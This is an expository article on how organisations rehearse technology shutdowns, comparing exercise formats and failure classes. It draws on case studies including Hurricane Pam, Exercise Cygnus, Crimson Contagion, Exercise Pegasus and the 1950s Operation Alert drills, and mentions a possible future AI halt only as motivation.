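# Tabletop, simulated, partial-live and full-live exercises for rehearsing technology shutdowns

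## The four exercise formats and what a shutdown rehearsal has to test

In a shutdown rehearsal, people practise doing without a technology they depend on. Hospitals practise treating patients without electronic records, internet companies disconnect their own data centres to see what breaks, and governments have grounded civil aircraft for such exercises. The question of how to rehearse a shutdown now also applies to artificial intelligence, because operators or governments might one day want an AI halt, a deliberate stop to running AI models, training them, or both.

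Until somebody tries it, a shutdown plan rests mostly on guesses about who will pick up the phone, whether the backup works and how long the staff can cope. A real shutdown would answer these questions, but it would also cause some of the harm that the plan exists to limit. Cheaper exercises do less harm but answer fewer of the questions. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) teaches this trade-off to beginners in *Continuum of Exercises*, a training page on which seminars demand the least commitment and full-scale exercises the most. The Missouri Office of Administration, in a standard for the state's computer systems, describes talking a plan through as the "most basic and least costly" kind of exercise. It adds that an exercise should "never disrupt normal operations", which, taken literally, would rule out switching off anything that people are using.

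Shutdown rehearsals take one of four formats. In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through a scenario and nobody operates or switches off anything. In a simulated exercise, staff make decisions in real time against scripted events or a model, while the real technology keeps running. In a partial-live exercise, the organisers withdraw the technology, but only at one site, in one region, for one function or from some users. In a full-live exercise, they withdraw it across the whole system, usually for a short time.

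### The seven official types

American emergency planners use different terms, which come from the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), FEMA's doctrine for designing, running and evaluating exercises for all kinds of emergencies. It has seven exercise types, four based on discussion and three on operations, in which people respond in real time.

| Official type | What the participants do | Nearest shutdown format |
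|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Listen to presentations about a plan or procedure, with little discussion | None; it prepares people for a tabletop exercise |
| Workshop | Produce something together, such as a draft plan or a mutual aid agreement | None; it prepares the plan |
| Tabletop | Discuss the problems that a facilitator sets them within a scenario | Tabletop |
| Game | Play under fixed rules, often in rival teams, and see what follows from their decisions | Tabletop if play is slow, simulated if players decide against the clock |
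| Drill | Carry out a single function within a single organisation | Simulated, or partial-live if the drill takes the real technology away |
| Functional | Run a command centre in real time against scripted events, usually without moving people or equipment | Simulated |
| Full-scale | Send real people and equipment from several agencies to a site | Simulated, unless the organisers also switch the technology off |

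A full-scale exercise, in the last row, need not involve any shutdown, though its name misleads people into thinking it must involve a full one. According to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, responders go to the scene and act "as if a real incident had occurred", and the organisers have to watch the safety of their props and special effects. CalHospitalPrepare's *What is the difference between a tabletop exercise, a drill* gives the example of real firefighters using real hoses to decontaminate mock victims of a simulated chemical spill.

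The same is true of the largest exercises. Every two years FEMA runs a National Level Exercise, which ends in a full-scale exercise with thousands of participants. The current one began in April 2026 and runs into 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026). It rehearses how agencies would coordinate after terrorists had damaged critical infrastructure through cyberattacks, a scenario close to a technology shutdown, but the damage is simulated. The participants include the state of Colorado and the trade association of the investor-owned electric utilities. For a separate programme of cyber exercises, the statute reproduced in PolicyRisk's *National Cyber Exercise Program* (2026) requires exercises that "simulate the partial or complete incapacitation" of a government or critical infrastructure network, as far as is practicable, so an agency can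 comply without shutting down any network.

The official scale mostly measures how much of the response is real, but a shutdown rehearsal also has to account for how much of the loss is real. Grance, Nolan and colleagues (2006) make this second distinction in *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*, written for the US standards agency NIST. They use "exercise" only for simulations, which don't touch the systems that do the daily work. They use "test" when staff act on an actual system, for example by cutting the power to it or to one of its components. A test can cover one component or everything that a plan relies on, which is roughly the difference between partial-live and full-live. They advise organisations to train people first, then exercise the plan, then test the systems.

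The formats can overlap in practice. Missouri's standard allows a functional exercise to include a real move to the alternate site or a real switch to the backup system, which would make it partly live. The format of a shutdown rehearsal depends on whether anybody actually lost the technology, whatever the organisers called the event.

### Stopping, carrying on and restarting

A rehearsal can test three separate things. The first is the stop, meaning whether somebody with the authority gives the order, whether it reaches the people at the controls, and whether the system shuts down. The second is whether essential work continues on the fallback, which is the manual method, older system or substitute used in the meantime. The third is whether the technology works again afterwards.

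Success at one of these is weak evidence about the other two. A bank might turn off its payment system within a minute but have no other way to make payments. Another might process payments on paper for a day, then find that its restored records don't match its customers' transactions.

Grance and colleagues make a similar division. They suggest that planners who cannot exercise a whole plan should pick one phase of it, such as activation, operation or reconstitution. Their activation phase, however, typically starts with a telephone call that brings in staff to carry out a contingency plan after an outage has already happened. Disaster exercises also start from an event that no one chose, such as the Pacific Northwest earthquake simulated in the National Level Exercise of 2022. Emergency-management exercises are therefore much more useful for learning how to keep operating than for learning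 how to decide on a shutdown. That decision may well be the hardest part of a deliberate shutdown, because an official has to accept harm that is certain now to avoid harm that is uncertain later.

The formats also differ in whether they can test the order to shut down, the switch and the restart. Officials in a tabletop exercise can work out who may give the order, but they cannot learn whether the switch works. Staff in a simulation can practise the steps of a restart, but they have to stop the real machine to find out whether it will start again.

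### Four measures for comparing rehearsals

Realism is how closely the people, time pressure and technology in an exercise match those in a real shutdown. An exercise can be realistic in one of these respects and not in others. DHS's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2007), an earlier edition of the doctrine, contrasts the slow-paced problem solving of a tabletop exercise with the rapid, spontaneous decisions of an emergency. A full-scale exercise restores the stress but leaves the technology running. When engineers unplug a server at a quiet hour, the failure is real, but the people handling it are relaxed and well rested.

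Cost is the money and staff time that the organisers spend on planning, running and evaluating the exercise. Disruption is the service that everyone else loses, along with any harm that follows. An exercise can be high in one and low in the other. Grance and colleagues estimate that planners usually start designing a functional exercise at least a few months ahead. The exercise itself lasts from several hours to several days, and it needs people to control the script, record what happens and play the parts of absent organisations. All of this adds to the cost but need not disrupt the public. Switching off a live system costs the organisers almost nothing but disrupts its users.

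The fourth measure is failures surfaced, meaning the faults an exercise revealed that its organisers had not known about or had not taken seriously. Finding such faults is the reason for holding the exercise, but this is the hardest of the four measures to assess. A raw count is a poor guide, since an exercise with more observers will produce more observations. A better test is whether the faults that appeared in a later emergency were ones the exercise had found. Comparing the formats on all four measures requires the record of actual rehearsals.

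A scripted exercise mainly tests problems that its planners foresaw. Organisers of a functional exercise work from a master list of simulated events, each with the response they expect, and send messages to the players at set times. In one sample message from Grance and colleagues, the vehicle carrying the backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will arrive three hours late. Such an exercise can show that people handle foreseen trouble badly, but it is much less likely to reveal a dependency that no one on the planning team knows about, because nobody will have written it in. Players sometimes surprise the planners with what they know. Still, a system that is really off will expose a forgotten connection whether or not anyone thought to ask about it.

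### Six classes of failure

The faults that matter in a shutdown fall into six classes, and one bad day can easily produce several of them.

- Unclear authority. People do not know who may order, refuse or reverse the shutdown, so two agencies each wait for the other to act.
- Broken communication. The order, or news of it, does not reach somebody who needs it: a chain of telephone calls ends at a manager who changed numbers last year.
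- Lost skills or too few staff. The manual method exists on paper, but the nurses on shift have never filled in a paper drug chart.
- Shared dependency. The main system and its fallback rely on the same component or supplier, as when the emergency telephones run over the network that engineers have just switched off.
- Overload of the fallback. The substitute works, but not at the volume it now has to carry. A telephone line with room for a hundred callers an hour receives ten thousand when the website goes dark.
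- Failed restart. The technology does not come back, or comes back damaged, because each of two servers needs the other to be running before it will start.

Unclear authority is probably the easiest of these problems to find, since a single question in a tabletop exercise can expose it. Shared dependencies are harder to find because the fallback looks independent on the diagram, and the only person who knows otherwise may work for a supplier that nobody invited. Overload depends on quantities, and people in a discussion tend to say that the staff will manage instead of working out the numbers.

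### From findings to repairs

Finding a fault in an exercise achieves little until somebody repairs it, and the American doctrine sets out a procedure for doing so. Immediately after the exercise, the players hold a "hotwash", a first discussion while memories are fresh, and the controllers and evaluators hold a separate debrief. The evaluators then compare what happened with what the plan required, assemble a single account of events, and trace each discrepancy to its root cause. The resulting after-action report sets out what the exercise showed and what needs correcting, and is accompanied by an improvement plan. Senior leaders review the draft, and a further meeting settles who is responsible for each correction and by what date. The 2007 edition from DHS also asks for intermediate benchmarks and regular progress reports that single out overdue corrections. Finally, a later exercise checks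 that the repair works.

In a June notice (Federal Register, 2026), FEMA estimated that 253 state, local and tribal governments submit 471 responses a year on the programme's three forms, one of which is the after-action report. The responses take an estimated 14,458 hours in total, or about 31 hours each. Some FEMA grants require this information.

A correction should be specific and measurable and have a deadline. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* gives a model example involving unclear authority. In the fictional Central City, several organisations respond to hazardous material spills and are confused about their roles. The city will therefore hold a seminar to clarify each organisation's roles, responsibilities and authorities, with the planning complete in 90 days and the list of invitees in 105. Those dates are easy to check, but a seminar is the least demanding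 of the seven exercise types, and holding one does not prove that the confusion has gone. Only another exercise or spill would show that, so the final check is the most important step to keep.

FEMA itself has had trouble following up on exercises and disasters. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *FEMA's Management of Corrective Actions and Lessons Learned from National-Level Exercises* (2012) criticised the agency for failing to complete and validate corrective actions, and for giving no clear guidance on tracking or prioritising them. The inspectors wanted FEMA to confirm each completed action through a further exercise or a real event, and FEMA agreed. Two years later GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the federal departments in these exercises tracked their own corrective actions but did not report on their status. In May 2020 GAO found that FEMA had completed after-action reviews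 for only 29 percent of disasters from 2017 through 2019, and that it still had no formal mechanism for tracking corrections.

DHS accepted the criticism and has since set up a system for ranking after-action reports and setting deadlines for them, according to the Congressional Research Service. It is difficult for outsiders to judge whether the repairs now get done, because the government does not release reports on the results of the National Level Exercises. The public cannot find out which faults an exercise revealed or whether the same ones recurred two years later.

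## Hurricane Pam, Exercise Cygnus and Crimson Contagion: warnings before Katrina and COVID-19

Officials held three large exercises shortly before real disasters of the kind they had rehearsed. In the Hurricane Pam exercise of July 2004, officials in Louisiana planned for a hurricane that would flood New Orleans, and Hurricane Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later. The British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus in October 2016, a little over three years before Covid-19. American health officials finished their own pandemic exercise, Crimson Contagion, in August 2019, about five months before the first American Covid case. The organisers of all three used discussion and simulation rather than switching anything off, and each government struggled with the real disaster despite having rehearsed.

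People usually give one of two explanations for why these exercises did not lead to adequate preparation. Either the exercises identified the right problems and nobody fixed them, or the scenarios left out what turned out to matter most, such as months of lockdown. Anyone designing a shutdown rehearsal needs to know which is right, because better follow-up solves only the first problem. If the scenario leaves out something important, acting on the findings mainly improves preparation for the wrong event.

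### Hurricane Pam, July 2004

Emergency planners had worried about New Orleans for years. The city lies below sea level, so the levees that keep water out would also trap any storm surge that came over them. In 1998 Hurricane Georges headed straight for the city and veered away at the last moment. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate homeland security committee's report on Katrina, describes what happened next. Louisiana asked FEMA in August 2000 for money to write a plan, and FEMA did not respond. A contractor began collecting data in late 2001 for $97,000, but budget problems, staff moves and arguments over scope kept interrupting the work. Money for the plan itself arrived in March 2004, and the state had to spend it by the end of September.

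The planners thought they had six weeks to prepare. That was too short to write a plan and then test it, as is normal, so they first designed an exercise from which to write the plan. Their imaginary storm, Hurricane Pam, was a slow-moving Category 3 that flooded the whole city. They predicted that 67,000 people would die and that 200,000 to 300,000 would need evacuation after the storm struck. Hospitals would fill up, and their backup generators would fail or run out of fuel before anyone could move the patients.

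More than 300 people met from 16 to 23 July 2004, representing 15 federal agencies, 20 state agencies, 13 parishes (Louisiana's counties) and five volunteer agencies. They worked in groups on search and rescue, shelter, temporary housing, medical care, schools and debris. A second contractor, Innovative Emergency Management (IEM), turned their notes into a 120-page draft plan by 6 August. The event was a cross between a workshop and a tabletop exercise. Nobody moved a bus or a patient, although the committee later called the event a "live rehearsal".

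The organisers originally proposed 14 elements, but FEMA thought this too expensive and the state dropped six, including evacuation before the storm. Witnesses told the committee that other studies and plans already covered evacuation, and a FEMA branch chief recalled that the state felt it had evacuation under control. Yet FEMA had estimated in a May 2002 study that about 100,000 people in the New Orleans area had no transport.

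The July workshops were meant to start a series. The next session, planned for September 2004, did not take place because FEMA could not find $15,000 for participants' travel. By late August 2005, FEMA had committed more than $1.5 million to the exercise, and the $15,000 was about 1 percent of that. The committee thought Louisiana should have considered paying for the travel.

Officials did not meet again until the end of July 2005. The meeting was meant to cover the distribution of supplies, but they talked mostly about buses. They judged that they had finished planning for supplies but had done less than a tenth of the planning for moving people. Joseph Matthews, the head of emergency preparedness in New Orleans, told them that the city had reserved buses but had too few qualified drivers. One FEMA transport official thought they would need 5,000 buses a day. The group settled on a timeline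 that put 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in position 50 hours before landfall. IEM delivered the draft transport plan to FEMA on 27 August, two days before Katrina came ashore. Under the timeline, the buses should have been in position by about then, but no level of government had arranged for them.

Parts of the draft plan did work. The participants had designed a rescue in stages: crews would take people from the water to the nearest high ground, and other teams would then take them to medical staging areas for triage. During Katrina, crews rescued thousands of people this way and took some of them to two of the three staging areas the planners had chosen. But many others waited on dry ground for days without food or water because there was no transport to take them further. Officials at the July 2005 workshop had identified almost exactly this gap.

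The head of IEM, a contractor with an interest in defending the exercise, told the Senate that it had saved lives. Eric Tolbert, FEMA's former director of response, also thought that the response would have gone worse without it. *Hurricane Katrina*, the Senate committee's full report, puts the number of dead at more than 1,500. The planners' figure of 67,000 was far too high, although FEMA's slides two days before landfall had warned that Katrina would exceed Pam's projections. The planners were much more accurate about how the response would fail. In its formal findings, the committee credited some officials with using the drafts successfully but concluded that many of the warnings had gone unheeded. A US House select committee, which held a separate inquiry, said that "Category 5 needs elicited a Category 1 response", even though it found that the exercise reflected an awareness of the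 danger at every level of government.

### Exercise Cygnus, October 2016

Exercise Cygnus was a simulated exercise and more demanding than Pam. According to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020), more than 950 people took part from 18 to 20 October 2016, doing their jobs from their usual workplaces as far as practicable and using telephone and email in real time. They came from the Department of Health and 12 other departments, the health service, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, which are partnerships of councils, emergency services and other local bodies. Ministers and officials held four mock meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. Planning had begun in 2014 but stopped for a time because of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa.

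The exercise opened in week seven of the response to "swan flu", an imaginary disease that had already been in Britain for several weeks. Up to half the population was expected to catch it, with 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The government had ordered a vaccine, but none had arrived.

Public Health England concluded that the country's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic", and supported this with 22 lessons. The 2011 national strategy referred to organisations that no longer existed. Some bodies had no written plans and relied on what their staff remembered of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and those staff were leaving. Demand for hospital beds, social care and the handling of the dead exceeded local capacity. The health service proposed to free beds by moving patients into social care. Local responders doubted that social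 care could take them, so participants noticed the overloaded fallback without having to move any patients.

They were less good at predicting how the public would react. Public Health England admitted that the scenario and the players' decisions rested on unsubstantiated assumptions about this. Estimates of staff absence at any one time ranged from about 30 percent in the planning figures to 50 percent at the Department for Work and Pensions. On the first day, the players began to consider rationing hospital treatment by each patient's chance of recovery, but they had no plan for explaining this to anyone. The same day, one of the agency's regional teams put out a practice message assuring the public that Britain was well prepared and had robust plans.

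Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19, traced what the government did with these findings. A cabinet sub-committee on threats and hazards discussed pandemic flu in February 2017. It did not mention the exercise's main conclusion, but agreed to examine three things: whether asking non-essential workers to stay at home would slow an outbreak, how different kinds of pandemic might behave, and what more radical measures might control transmission. In March the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to do this work, but the board's plan, a month later, included none of the three.

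The rest of the programme fell behind schedule. In August 2017 the official in charge of civil contingencies warned that the Department of Health had committed too few resources to it. Ministers had wanted everything finished by early 2018, but in April 2018 they promised a further update in early 2019. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal then took priority, according to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and then not again until 23 January 2020. The sub-committee did not meet again after February 2017. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that he knew of the exercise and the board and found that reassuring.

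Few outsiders had read the findings of Cygnus, so few could have complained. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums took part in the exercise, and the Local Government Association did not see the conclusions until another body went to court in 2020. In May of that year *The Guardian* obtained the report and presented it as an unheeded warning about care homes (BreakingNews.ie, *UK was insufficiently prepared for pandemic, secret document reveals*, 2020).

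Covid-19 then showed that the UK had no system for testing and tracing people in large numbers, a failure that Cygnus had not tested for. Public Health England had considered a few hundred people to be large-scale testing for a dangerous new infection, and the government had to build anything larger from scratch during the pandemic. Hallett concluded that "the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic" and found that the government virtually abandoned its 2011 strategy as soon as it had to deal with the virus.

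### Crimson Contagion, January to August 2019

Crimson Contagion came last and involved the most organisations. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) prepared for it during 2019 with a tabletop exercise for its own staff in January, another for Chicago and Illinois in April, and a seminar for federal agencies in May. The main event was a functional exercise from 13 to 16 August. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists among the participants 12 states, 19 federal bodies, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, 74 local health departments or regional coalitions, 87 hospitals, and more than 100 private organisations. They opened over 35 operations centres.

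In the Crimson Contagion scenario, tourists catch a new strain of bird flu in China and carry it home by plane, and doctors find the first American case in Chicago. The exercise starts 47 days later, when forecasters in the scenario expect 110 million Americans to fall ill, 7.7 million to be hospitalized and 586,000 to die.

The players could not agree who was in charge. Federal plans made HHS the lead agency. Senior officials had accepted this in an earlier 90-minute tabletop exercise, and the seminar in May confirmed it, but players disagreed in August, when they had to send their questions and requests to somebody. Some thought HHS led the whole response, while others thought it led the medical side and FEMA managed everything else. A 2003 presidential directive pointed to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Another, from 2016, allowed a different department to lead but gave it no way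 to assign work to the other departments or pay them. HHS and FEMA each sent a briefing to the White House, and senior officials did not know which one to use.

It was just as unclear where the money would come from. HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other supplies. FEMA has a large disaster fund, which a president can open with a declaration under the Stafford Act, the main American disaster law. But the act's definition of a major disaster does not explicitly cover a pandemic. The alternative was to ask Congress, which could take two months or more. Illinois and Chicago asked to divert grants they already had. Federal officials agreed during the four days but never in writing, and no one could spend the money without written approval.

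The United States made too few masks, syringes and needles for a severe pandemic, and HHS expected foreign governments to keep their stocks for their own citizens. States had no standard form for requesting help, so they wrote essay-like requests. Federal agencies often failed to acknowledge these, so the states sent them again, and the duplicates slowed everyone down. At least one state asked for its full allocation of ventilators and was surprised when HHS refused. The participants never worked out whether the government could use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies produce the missing supplies.

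A few findings concerned technology that people were actually using. When officials told much of the workforce to stay away from the office, organisations discovered that they had too few laptops, too little bandwidth and limits on how many people could log in remotely at once. These complaints suggest that people had tried working remotely. But 24 of the 29 agencies invited to an emergency meeting joined it online without serious trouble.

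The assistant secretary responsible for preparedness signed the covering letter on 9 December 2019, and the final report is dated January 2020. HHS told recipients to keep it in a locked container and released it to the public in September 2020 only in response to a freedom of information request. By then hospitals had experienced the shortages it described. HHS had thought a nationwide emergency declaration under the Stafford Act unlikely, but the president made one in March 2020. The argument about who was in charge was still unresolved when the pandemic began, and FEMA took over coordination of the response from HHS that same March.

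### Unheeded findings or the wrong scenario

The New Orleans bus shortage is the clearest case of a known problem that nobody fixed. Officials had identified the shortage, quantified it and written down when the buses had to be in place. The British findings on social care and hospital capacity are another example. A shortage of care beds matters in any severe respiratory epidemic, so Cygnus's assumption of influenza does not excuse the failure to address it.

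The British government acted on at least some of the lessons of Exercise Cygnus. In October 2020 a minister told Parliament that the government had accepted all 22 of the exercise's recommendations and acted on each, according to parliamentary records republished by the website Parallel Parliament (2020). The minister cited a draft Pandemic Influenza Bill, which officials could quickly adapt when they needed emergency legislation for Covid-19. Cygnus had left out family doctors and other primary care, so NHS England sponsored a follow-up, Exercise Pica, in September 2018 to cover them, according to a document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published.

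The UK government's *About Exercise Cygnus* describes actions on all 22 recommendations as "taken forward", which could mean anything from completed to only discussed. The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* reports that eight of the 22 were incomplete in Scotland when Covid-19 arrived, including those on expanding social care and checking that staff's protective masks fitted.

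The finished repairs were mostly documents: a draft bill, a rescue procedure and a design for medical staging areas. Repairs that needed drivers, care beds or fitted masks stalled. Three exercises are too few to prove a rule, but the apparent pattern makes sense. A civil servant can draft a bill within an existing job, while spare capacity costs money every year and looks like waste until an emergency comes.

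The case against the scenarios is also strong. Hallett found that no exercise anywhere in the United Kingdom had tested a pandemic-scale outbreak of a new infectious disease, so nobody had practised mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or lockdown. She called the stay-at-home order of 23 March 2020 "hitherto unimaginable". The exercises were almost certain to leave out these measures because they began after the disease had spread widely. Cygnus opened in week seven and Crimson Contagion on day 47, so the players had to cope with a pandemic and could no longer choose whether to try to stop it.

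This is the most important omission for anyone planning a shutdown, because a lockdown is itself a deliberate shutdown of schools, shops and offices. Neither government had rehearsed deciding to impose one on a whole country.

Crimson Contagion came closer to the conditions of COVID-19. Its players dealt with school closures and found that states closing schools at different times caused confusion. They also noticed that continuity plans assumed a short interruption, whereas a pandemic might last a year or more. A four-day exercise could record that concern, but it could not show participants what a workforce is like in the eighth month. The scenario was also easier than COVID-19 in one respect, because some existing antiviral drugs worked against the imaginary virus and the government had a partly effective vaccine in store.

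The two explanations overlap, because planners had already identified some of what the scenarios omitted and set it aside. The British sub-committee had asked for work on keeping people at home, but the readiness board left it out. The Department of Health had started to study how East Asian countries quarantined people, then put the study on hold to save staff time. Another British exercise, Alice, had dealt with dangerous new infections, but nobody combined its results with those of Cygnus to ask how the country might halt a new disease that spread as widely as flu. The Local Government Association first heard of Alice in 2022, and its chief executive told the inquiry that knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed local planning. In Louisiana, too, the organisers knew about pre-storm evacuation but dropped it because they assumed existing plans would do.

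An official in 2017 could not know which of the 22 lessons would matter, as an inquiry can afterwards. These three exercises are also famous because disasters followed them. Many others must have produced equally alarming reports about events that never happened, and nobody goes back to ask whether ignoring those reports was sensible. Hallett's comparison with South Korea does not depend on guessing what a better exercise would have done. After an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in 2015, South Korea built isolation rooms and a network of public and private laboratories, and it was able to find and isolate Covid-19 cases early in 2020. Britain had not had a similar MERS outbreak. A real emergency may persuade a government to spend money where a simulated one does not, though a comparison with one country that differs in many other ways can't establish that.

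After Pam, the failure was mostly one of follow-up, made worse by a deliberate cut in scope. In Britain, poor follow-up and the gap in the scenarios both played a part, though the gap probably mattered more for the lockdown. In the United States, officials had hardly any time to act between the final report and the arrival of the virus, so criticism has to go further back. HHS had designed the exercise in response to weaknesses it had already seen in the 2009 pandemic and the Ebola and Zika outbreaks.

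### Exercise Pegasus, 2025

Britain's next national pandemic exercise corrected several of these faults. A ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025) sets out the design of Exercise Pegasus, which took place on three days in autumn 2025. The scenario was an outbreak of a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis, so the players could not simply use the influenza plan. The first day, 18 September, dealt with the emergence of the disease, the second, 9 October, with containing it, and the third, 30 October, with limiting the damage after containment had failed. Cygnus had skipped the early stages. Every government department took part in Pegasus, along with the devolved governments, public agencies and representatives of the local resilience forums. An earlier statement on Parallel Parliament (2025) called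 it the largest pandemic simulation in British history.

The government planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for the summer of 2026, a stage that Cygnus had not reached.

Some results have already reached policy. The government published a new pandemic strategy on 25 March 2026, according to *Pandemic Preparedness strategy published* (2026), a notice from ADPH, the association of British public health directors. According to the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, it builds on early findings from Pegasus and replaces the 2011 influenza strategy. The UK government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* promises permanent services for large-scale testing and contact tracing, and bigger stocks of the chemicals that tests require. The trade magazine National Health Executive reported that officials will also draft an "All Pandemic Hazards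 Bill" and prepare community protection measures in advance. These measures address gaps from 2020, and the testing services at least are expensive. They are hard to credit to Pegasus, however, because Hallett had already called for most of them in 2024.

The full findings are taking longer. The inquiry had recommended a national exercise at least every three years, covering every stage of a pandemic and multiple waves over several years (Scottish Government, 2026). It also wanted each government to publish its findings within three months and an action plan within six, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the post-exercise report would appear that winter, more than a year after the third exercise day (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Even if the three months were counted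 from the recovery phase in the summer, they would have ended in the autumn. This is much faster than Cygnus, whose report was not made public for almost three years, but officials will have spent most of the time between one exercise and the next without the complete results.

Pegasus also left the public out. In a simulation, ministers can practise ordering people to stay at home, and staff can draft the announcement and deal with invented complaints, but nobody outside the exercise has to obey. Public Health England noticed in 2016 that its players were guessing how people would behave, and another simulation, however large, only makes those guesses better informed.

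## Operation Alert: nationwide civil defence drills with compulsory public participation

Between 1954 and 1961 the American government required ordinary people to take part in an annual civil defence drill called Operation Alert. Officials simulated a Soviet bomber attack on dozens of cities, and people there had to take cover for 15 minutes when the sirens sounded. Federal officials meanwhile practised leaving Washington. The next day, according to PBS, newspapers published the number of imaginary bombs, the cities hit and the number of simulated deaths.

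The drill of 14 June 1954 covered 41 American cities. *U.S. Tests Civil Defence In Atomic Attack* (1954), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, put the simulated death toll at 12 million if nobody left the cities beforehand. The drill also revealed that several cities had inadequate warning systems, particularly in residential areas. In New York, by contrast, CBS News' *Almanac* (2015) describes Times Square as deserted less than two minutes after the signal.

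### 15 June 1955

The 1955 drill was larger. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Civil Defense, 1955*, President Eisenhower left the White House by car just after noon, more than three hours before the simulated bomb was due, and headed for a secret site in Virginia. On the road he signed a proclamation of a civil defence emergency, and someone in the car radioed the news to Val Peterson, the head of federal civil defence. Sirens sounded in Washington shortly after Eisenhower left. About 15,000 officials and employees set out for relocation sites. The other federal workers, more than 200,000 of them, were to leave their buildings for a few minutes and then go back to work, according to a newspaper preview, *Mock Atomic Attack To Test U.S. Cities* (1955).

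The first imaginary bomb fell on New Bedford, Massachusetts, at 1:22 p.m. Providence and Boston followed two minutes later, and southern California at 1:26. The Department of Transportation counts 55 target cities on the mainland and six in the territories, though the preview had listed 49 on the mainland and six in the territories. Thirteen cities had no notice that they would be targets.

When the sirens sounded in New York, most people went indoors for about ten minutes, until the all-clear sounded four minutes early. Wall Street suspended trading. At Yankee Stadium the baseball game stopped for 23 minutes, but the 17,000 spectators stayed in their seats. In Philadelphia, which had received no warning, most drivers kept driving and most pedestrians kept walking. Government workers in Atlanta, Honolulu and Los Angeles went to the shelters, while almost everybody else ignored the sirens.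 Houston evacuated 275 downtown blocks, and Denver sent about 2,400 people to the mountains.

The simulated hydrogen bomb reached Washington shortly after 3:25 p.m. Congress had no relocation site and kept working in the Capitol. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, stayed in his office throughout and left for New York at four. Eisenhower broadcast to the country from the relocation centre, but the networks had only an hour's notice, and just two television networks carried the speech live. He then met his senior officials for 90 minutes and drove on to his own hideout.

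That evening the Federal Civil Defense Administration estimated 5 million dead, almost 5 million injured and 10 million homeless. The estimated death toll in 1954 was 12 million. These totals depended on how many bombs the planners imagined and how many people they assumed had already left, so the fall does not mean that Americans had become safer in a year.

### What was live and what was simulated

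During Operation Alert, officials actually left Washington and the streets of New York emptied, but the bombs, fallout and survivors were imaginary. Telephones, radio and roads all worked, so the operation was closer to a full-scale exercise in FEMA's sense than to a full-live one. Civil aircraft were grounded for a separate series of military exercises, Operation Sky Shield.

The government relocated for three days, but it never depended entirely on its new offices. The CIA's *IAC Plan for Operation Alert 1955* (1955) sets out how a committee of intelligence agencies would test communications between the sites on 16 June, using a subject announced about 24 hours ahead. If a real emergency arose during the drill, the committee would meet at its usual place in Washington. This was sensible while Washington was intact, but it meant that the relocation sites never had to handle the most urgent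 work.

Several of the faults were problems of authority and communication. Governor Averell Harriman of New York took shelter and complained that Washington had still not told him what it expected of a governor. Reporters joked that "everything is simulated but the confusion". More than 100 of them waited at a secret press centre for news of the attack, but the wire services carried it hours before the official announcements. Bellboys at a local hotel were already discussing what was about to happen.

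The drill led officials to fix at least one fault. A Top Secret memorandum, the White House's *[Defense] Emergency Action Papers* (1956), recorded that the drill had shown that certain documents for the president needed to be prepared in advance. It gave agencies instructions for choosing the most important actions and drafting the papers for them. The fixes that officials completed after Hurricane Pam and Exercise Cygnus were also mostly documents.

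The organisers later removed some of the advance notice. In 1960, members of the National Security Council learned by telephone that their meeting had moved, and flew to a relocation site called High Point, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 443d NSC Meeting*. The scenarios could still include time to prepare. In a CIA planning note (1958) for the 1959 drill, political tension gives the government time to order its relocation teams out before the first explosion.

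None of the drills could show whether officials would leave their families behind in a real attack, or how survivors would find food and medical care in a ruined city. The drills also stopped things too briefly to test how people would live without them. For example, a baseball game can resume after 23 minutes with no harm done.

### Portland, 27 September 1955

During Operation Alert 1955, Fred Peterson, the mayor of Portland, Oregon, was told that the city had hypothetically saved more than 70,000 lives, a figure that assumed it could evacuate on three hours' warning. Peterson asked whether it actually could, and his staff replied that they could find out only through a real test. So the city evacuated about 1,000 downtown blocks in Operation Green Light. Spokane, Washington, had held a similar evacuation in April 1954, when about 18,000 people walked out of some 70 blocks with soldiers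 and tanks in the streets, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Then and Now*.

The City of Portland's *Operation Green Light* (1955) reports that before the test, engineers spent about $30,000 rewiring the traffic lights at 181 junctions so that two switches would set them all to a fixed pattern. Drivers went straight on at green and turned with the traffic at red, which led them out of the centre without crossing another stream of cars.

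The sirens sounded at 3:10 p.m., during one of the heaviest rainstorms of the year. The Oregon Encyclopedia's *Portland Civil Defense* gives the time as 3:05. Police in the surrounding counties stopped traffic heading for the city. Observers reported the area clear at 3:44, after 34 minutes, and the all-clear followed at 3:59. By then 101,074 people had left, 11,380 of them on foot, along with 29,423 vehicles. About 22,000 schoolchildren also went home. There were no accidents, but one utility worker had a heart attack.

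The test revealed faults the planners had missed on paper. Drivers did not choose the routes the engineers expected, so they overloaded one bridge and hardly used another after the first few minutes. Flashing amber lights, which the planners had added as an extra warning, made some drivers stop. During preparations, somebody asked whether the police could direct traffic for a civil defence test when there was no emergency, and the council amended the traffic code to make sure they could.

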